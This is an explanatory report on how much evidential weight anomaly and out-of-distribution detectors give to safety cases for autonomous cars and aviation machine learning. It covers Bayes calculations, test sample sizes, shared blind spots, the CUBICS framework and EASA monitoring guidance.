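Rerunning a simulation can show whether an alarm was useful. *Dual Stress* (2026) reran 85 simulated collisions in which a monitor had raised an alarm, this time applying full braking from the moment of the alarm. The car avoided the collision in 82 of them. The paper did not run the same experiment with braking at moments when there was no alarm. If that prevented nearly as many collisions, the benefit would come from braking itself rather than from the monitor.

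The robot-arm study that restarted failed runs from saved moments also compared ways of judging a monitor. Using the usual measures of detection and timing, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues would have approved the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons. When they instead calculated whether stopping and resetting the robot at each alarm saved time overall, never intervening did at least as well as using a monitor in all 15 comparisons. These robots failed fairly rarely, and the calculation again counts only lost time.

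Field results are scarcer and provide less information about accuracy. *SENTIL* (2026) describes a monitor that checked 60 safety rules on a real autonomous vehicle during two hours of driving over 87 kilometres. It ran on a Raspberry Pi, which shows that a computer the size of a bank card can handle these checks on the road. The monitor flagged 23 violations in 612,000 rounds of checking, but without an independent record of what happened, that count can't be used to calculate recall or precision.

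A manufacturer whose cars are in customers' hands can at least count how often they stop. For BMW's traffic-jam system, Werling and colleagues treat frequent fallback manoeuvres as a safety matter as well as a nuisance. A dedicated team works around the clock to analyse every fallback manoeuvre in the fleet. If incidents cluster unexpectedly on one stretch of road, preset criteria require BMW to shut the system down there immediately. Werling and colleagues write that the system is operating within expected norms, but they give no figures for how often the cars stop or how many stops were necessary.

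## How much can a detector's output count as evidence in a safety case?

Test results count as evidence in a safety case only as part of an argument. Suppose the braking car is approaching a stopped vehicle and its anomaly detector has raised no alarm. To conclude that the car is safe, its developers need four premises:

- the danger, if there is one, affects something the detector measures
- the developers know how often the detector misses that kind of danger
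- the distance network is accurate enough while the detector is silent
- the fallback prevents a crash when the detector does raise an alarm

The fallback is on the list because a safety case covers all of the car's trips, including those with alarms.

Any of these premises can be false while the others are true. Invisible ice leaves the camera image unchanged, so a detector that scores images can't detect it. Dario and colleagues point out that some failures come from faults that do not appear in a network's inputs. A memory error in the computer that runs the network would be an example. A detector may have a good record in rain but no record in smoke. The network may be wrong on images that pass every check, as it was for 17.7 per cent of the runway images that all three monitors accepted. The fallback may also be unsafe, as it was when Cruise's taxi began its fallback with a pedestrian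 underneath it.

Several small weaknesses can combine into a large one. Suppose 80 per cent of dangerous situations affect the camera image, the detector catches 90 per cent of those, and the fallback then works 95 per cent of the time. The detector and fallback together prevent 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 68 per cent, of the crashes that would otherwise happen. Of the remaining 32 percentage points, 20 come from dangers that the image doesn't show, and a test of the detector's recall would probably not include them.

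### What silence is worth

Bayes' rule gives the effect of silence on the odds of danger:

- odds after silence = odds before × (share of dangerous cases without an alarm ÷ share of safe cases without an alarm)

A detector with a recall of 0.9 is silent in 10 per cent of dangerous cases. If its false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, it is silent in 95 per cent of safe ones. Silence therefore multiplies the odds of danger by 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.105. If one approach in 1,000 is dangerous, silence lowers the chance of danger to about one in 9,500. An alarm multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, but the chance of danger is still below 2 per cent.

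The factor of 9.5 applies only to dangers like those in the test. If a danger has no effect on the detector's score, the alarm goes off 5 per cent of the time, the same rate as on a safe approach, so silence leaves the odds of danger unchanged. The table shows the factor by which silence reduces the odds when the detector responds to some dangers but not others.

| Share of dangers with no effect on the score | Recall of 0.9 for the rest | Recall of 0.999 for the rest |
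|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 950 |
| 1% | 8.8 | 91 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |

If one danger in ten has no effect on the score, raising recall on the others from 0.9 to 0.999 improves the factor only from 5.1 to 9.9. Adding a sensor that detects the remaining tenth with a recall of 0.9 would improve it almost as much. Developers can't get the share in the first column from a test set, because the set contains only dangers that somebody thought to include.

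A long period without an alarm is not much better evidence of safety than a short one, because neighbouring frames are so alike. A detector that misses a danger in one frame will probably miss it in the next nine.

### How many dangerous cases a test needs

A detector with a true miss rate of p has a (1 − p)^n chance of catching all n independent dangerous cases. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below a limit, the developers need the detector to catch every case in a test large enough that this chance is at most 5 per cent when p equals the limit.

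| Miss rate to rule out | Dangerous cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A single miss raises the requirement for 0.1 per cent from 2,995 cases to about 4,740.

The test cases have to be dangerous and independent. Three thousand frames from 100 approaches are closer to 100 cases than to 3,000, and 100 cases without a miss show only that the miss rate is below about 3 per cent. If a car meets a certain danger once in 1,000 hours, collecting 3,000 cases takes 3 million hours of driving, or 300 days for a fleet of 1,000 cars each driving ten hours a day. Simulation is faster, but it requires assuming that the detector responds to simulated images as it does to real ones.

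The result also holds for only one kind of danger and one version of the software. Ten kinds of danger require about 30,000 cases, and after retraining the detector the developers would, strictly speaking, have to start counting again. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) conclude in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that very high confidence requires a thorough understanding of the system as well as testing. Engineers can understand a radar brake this well because its behaviour follows from a few equations, but they understand a neural network that monitors another neural network much less well.

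### Blind spots in common

Even an accurately measured miss rate can mislead if the detector and the network fail on the same inputs. Developers often train both on the same images, so if those images lack a case, such as the unusually small car described earlier, both may fail on it. Hodge and colleagues attribute such failures to a shortage of unusual training examples, which limits what both the network and its detector can learn.

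Suppose the network is wrong in 1 per cent of cases and the detector catches 99 per cent of the errors in a test. One case in 10,000 should then contain an undetected error. But if one error in ten comes from a gap in the shared training data, and the detector catches none of those, the rate is

- 0.01 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.00109

That is about 11 times the expected rate, and the test would not have revealed it unless it included examples from the gap.

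A detector that runs as separate software can still fail in the same cases as the network it monitors. Hodge and colleagues distinguish a "filter", a detector that forms part of the network, from a "wrapper", a second algorithm placed around it. A filter is more efficient because only one algorithm runs, but its performance depends closely on the network's. A wrapper makes its own prediction, but it has the same gaps as the network if both learned from the same data.

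Wrong labels can also affect both. Hodge and colleagues describe an experiment by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, who tested 20 detection algorithms after training with unreliable labels. Detection became clearly worse overall, by amounts that were hard to predict.

Very large pre-trained models used as detectors may have been trained on the inputs they are supposed to flag, because their training data come from many sources. Such a detector could fail to flag an object that was absent from the training data of the car's own network. Developers can also use these models to generate images that fill gaps in the training set, but Hodge and colleagues warn that the generated images are based on the existing data and can reinforce its biases.

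### Where detection fits in development

Hodge and colleagues propose using OOD detection throughout a system's life, not only during operation. Their lifecycle draws partly on AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. In that approach, developers build an argument that each learned component's requirements satisfy the safety requirements of the whole system.

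| Stage | Use of OOD detection | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| System specification | Set a measurable target, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given recall | The detector has a testable requirement |
| Data management | Find gaps, wrong labels and images from outside the ODD | The data represent the ODD |
| Learning and verification | Find regions where the network learned poorly | The network is ready for release |
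| Operation | Detect unusual inputs, gradual shifts and new scenarios | The design assumptions still hold |

A detector's output is probably easiest to use as evidence before release. Engineers can examine every flagged image and lose only time on false alarms. If they find a gap, they can collect more data or narrow the ODD. On the road, the car has to respond to a flag within seconds, and nobody can check whether the flag was right.

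The claim in the last row is also weaker than "the car is safe". An alarm there means only that the safety case has no evidence about the input, but the input may still be harmless.

Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, since a system that performs correctly 99 per cent of the time can still cause serious accidents in the other 1 per cent. They describe several further difficulties:

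- The written specification may differ from what people actually want the system to do. A detector that keeps learning after release can widen this difference, because its own specification changes too.
- Something new in meaning may have almost the same shape and texture as something familiar, so a detector that relies on those features can miss it.
- A detector tuned to notice slight differences in meaning may become unreliable when there is a little noise.
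- Few papers report how long their detectors take to run, and even fewer give the longest possible time, although an occasional slow answer uses up road that the car needs for braking.

Hodge and colleagues doubt that ensembles and dropout sampling are good enough for most safety-critical uses during operation, but they accept both methods for verification before release and for systems with low safety requirements.

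### Separate evidence for each situation

The miss rate and the network's reliability both depend on conditions, so a safety case needs separate figures for rain, darkness and fog. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose in *CUBICS* that such figures be collected from vehicles in service. A learned component can run in "shadow mode", processing real images without influencing the car, so its mistakes cause no harm.

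The CUBICS framework divides the ODD into situations such as "rain, low wind, night". Each component has a contract whose assumptions are beliefs about the current situation and whose guarantees are beliefs about how reliably the component works in each situation. ReSonAte's failure rates also depend on conditions, but its developers estimate them from simulations beforehand, whereas CUBICS updates its figures as field data arrive.

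The beliefs are written in subjective logic, a form of probability that separates a lack of evidence from evidence of failure. After r successes and s failures,

- belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

The three always add up to 1, and with no data the uncertainty is 1. To get a single expected success rate, CUBICS adds a share of the uncertainty to the belief:

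- expected success rate = belief + a × uncertainty

Here a is the success rate assumed before any data arrive, typically 0.5. If a component has found 5 pedestrians and missed 17, the belief is 5 ÷ 24 = 0.21, the uncertainty is 2 ÷ 24 = 0.08, and the expected success rate is 0.25. CUBICS can also combine the results for different situations into one overall figure, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

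Herd and colleagues first tested the framework on a simulated component with known failure rates. Rain, wind and time of day, each with two values, gave eight situations. Over 5,000 cycles, the estimates approached the true rates, though they remained more uncertain in rare situations than in common ones. Because the simulation was built to satisfy the framework's assumptions, this confirms that the arithmetic works when those assumptions hold.

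### When the situation is uncertain

In the simulation, CUBICS always received the true situation. A real car may not be able to distinguish fog from light rain. When the situation is uncertain, CUBICS divides each result among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If the estimated probability is 20 per cent for fog and 80 per cent for clear weather, a failure adds 0.2 to the failure count for fog and 0.8 to the failure count for clear weather.

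This rule can settle on the wrong answer. Suppose a component fails in 1 per cent of encounters in clear weather and 50 per cent in fog, and the car always gives the true weather a probability of 80 per cent. After 1,000 encounters in each, there have been 10 failures in clear weather and 500 in fog. CUBICS would calculate:

- clear weather: (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 500) ÷ 1,000 = 10.8 per cent
- fog: (0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 10) ÷ 1,000 = 40.2 per cent

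The rule underestimates the failure rate in fog because it ignores that a failure is itself evidence of fog. More data would not correct this error, yet the stated uncertainty falls to about 0.002. With these failure rates, a full Bayesian calculation would raise the probability of fog after a failure from 20 to 93 per cent and assign the failure mostly to fog.

### Results on road images

Herd and colleagues then trained an object detector on BDD100K, a dataset of 100,000 labelled driving images. They used the dataset's 10,000 validation images to compare the situation-based figures with a single pooled rate, counting each pedestrian the detector found as a success and each one it missed as a failure.

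| Situation | Found | Missed | Uncertainty | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
| Clear, day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.005 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

The poor result in fog barely affects the pooled rate because so few of the pedestrians were in foggy images. Combining the results for each situation into one overall figure gives the same 0.653 as pooling, with about 21 times the uncertainty. But that uncertainty is still only 0.0017, so readers would not notice the problem in fog from the overall figure either. They would need to see the results for each situation separately.

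Herd and colleagues use the foggy images as an example of a situation that needs more tests because the result is so uncertain. But the figures already indicate that the success rate is lower in fog than on clear days. If the 22 pedestrians are independent cases, a 95 per cent interval for the rate in fog runs from about 10 to 43 per cent, well below the 65 per cent for clear days. The main doubt is whether they are independent, since several may have been in the same image.

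With so little evidence, the starting assumption, a, also matters. Changing a from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the expected rate in fog from 0.217 to 0.283 but barely affects the rate for clear days. The detector missed the only case of a truck on a foggy night. For trucks in those conditions, CUBICS gives an expected success rate of 0.333 with an uncertainty of 0.667. The 0.333 comes entirely from the starting assumption, so a safety case should not treat it as a measurement.

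Mislabelled situations are a greater threat. Herd and colleagues moved part of the clear-day evidence into other situations and found that even small amounts visibly raised the estimate for fog. Under their formulas, counting just 1 per cent of the clear-day pedestrians as foggy would raise the expected success rate in fog from 0.25 to about 0.51 and lower the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030. For a rare situation like this one, the estimate becomes both more wrong and more certain, although Herd and colleagues conclude that such errors mainly make the figures less specific rather than overconfident.

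They acknowledge several other limits:

- A missed pedestrian counts the same whether nearby and in full view or distant and mostly hidden.
- The number of situations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations, and the 24,650 pedestrians in the test would provide an average of 24 for each.
- CUBICS never discounts old data. If a camera misses 1 per cent of 10,000 pedestrians and then, after its lens wears, 10 per cent of the next 1,000, the recorded rate is only 1.8 per cent.
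- The overall figure leaves out any situation that nobody defined.

A further problem is that missed pedestrians are harder to count in field data. People had labelled the pedestrians in BDD100K, so the researchers could count the ones the detector missed. Data from a car in shadow mode have no such labels. If radar is the only check on the camera, the count will leave out pedestrians that both sensors missed, and those are the most dangerous misses.

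### What standards and regulators ask for

Regulators and standards bodies have begun to write monitoring into their guidance, and aviation provides a detailed example. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, published Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* in March 2024. Under its monitoring objectives, developers should design a system that can

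- indicate how much confidence to place in the learned component's output
- check that inputs are within the ODD, in both range and distribution
- check that outputs are within specified performance limits
- check that confidence in the outputs stays at the specified level

Developers must also record the results of the three checks. Checking the distribution as well as the range is important because a low sun and a wet runway may each be within limits even if the two never occurred together in training.

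These objectives concern unusual inputs and unreliable outputs, but none sets a maximum miss rate. A developer could therefore install all the required checks and still lack the evidence to argue that the system is safe when no alarm is raised. The performance check is also hard to carry out in flight because the correct output is usually unknown.

EASA doesn't let monitoring replace evidence about the network itself. Its guidance treats "learning assurance" as a prerequisite. This covers how developers prepare the data and train and verify the model. An applicant following EASA's guidance would need evidence from both learning assurance and monitoring. ASTM's F3269 instead relies on verified components around a function that may remain unverified.

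The ODD check depends on a well-defined ODD. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives limited guidance on translating assumptions about how a whole aircraft operates into an ODD for one learned component. For example, "a normal approach in good visibility" would have to become limits on the images a runway detector receives.

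EASA calls Issue 02 a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. It covers AI that assists people or works with them. *EASA Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026) places systems that operate with little or no human intervention in Level 3. In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on Proposed Issue 03, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning.

EASA is still developing formal rules for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency published its first proposal, a set of detailed specifications, in November 2025 and that comments closed in March 2026. In September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

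For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality and ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety and AI. Fraunhofer IKS, the German institute where Herd and colleagues work, combines both with the older ISO 26262, on functional safety, in a single lifecycle. Its white paper lists operational monitoring at several levels as one of three elements that span this lifecycle. Herd and colleagues note that ISO 26262 allows arguments based on a component's record in use but doesn't explain how to build one for a learned component whose performance changes with its surroundings.

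### Changing a safety case during operation

A safety case that was sound at release can become unsound when roads, weather, sensors or software change. Researchers therefore propose dynamic safety cases, which engineers keep up to date with evidence from operation. Herd and colleagues describe the process as monitoring the system's behaviour, detecting weaknesses in the argument, and revising the case. Suppose the case includes the claim that a car's camera system misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 in rain. Engineers would link this claim to a count of misses in the fleet, so that they learn when the evidence no longer supports it.

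EASA's guidance divides this work between two organisations. The operator, such as an airline, monitors whether its daily use of the system is safe. The applicant, which sought approval for the product, looks for deviations from expected behaviour and for inputs that drift from the original ODD assumptions. Accident investigators also use recorded data, but to reconstruct individual events.

This arrangement makes clear who monitors the evidence, but not who may change a claim. CUBICS can update an estimate automatically, and Hodge and colleagues suggest that OOD detection could trigger retraining of the model and the detector and an update to the safety case, but triggering a revision is different from approving it. If the car retrained its own detector and then accepted the new version, the miss rate in the safety case would describe a detector no longer in use. EASA's guidance reflects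 this concern. It lets developers reuse some earlier evidence when they change a learned component, but applies the monitoring objectives to every kind of change it lists.

A sensible rule would let software narrow a safety claim but allow only people to widen it. Removing rain from the ODD reduces availability but is unlikely to create danger if cars already in the rain can stop safely. Adding it back exposes people to risk, so the manufacturer should have to present new evidence to an independent reviewer. BMW already has preset criteria for one such restriction, shutting down its traffic-jam system on a stretch of road.

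Withdrawing a safety claim also takes less evidence than restoring it. Suppose the manufacturer suspends driving in rain if the cars miss at least five pedestrians in a batch of 1,000 encounters. If the true miss rate is exactly one in 1,000, only about one batch in 270 will lead to a suspension by chance. If the rate has risen to one in 100, 97 per cent of batches will. Five misses in a batch are therefore enough to withdraw the claim that the miss rate is at most one in 1,000. To restore it with 95 per cent confidence, the manufacturer would need about 3,000 new encounters without a miss.
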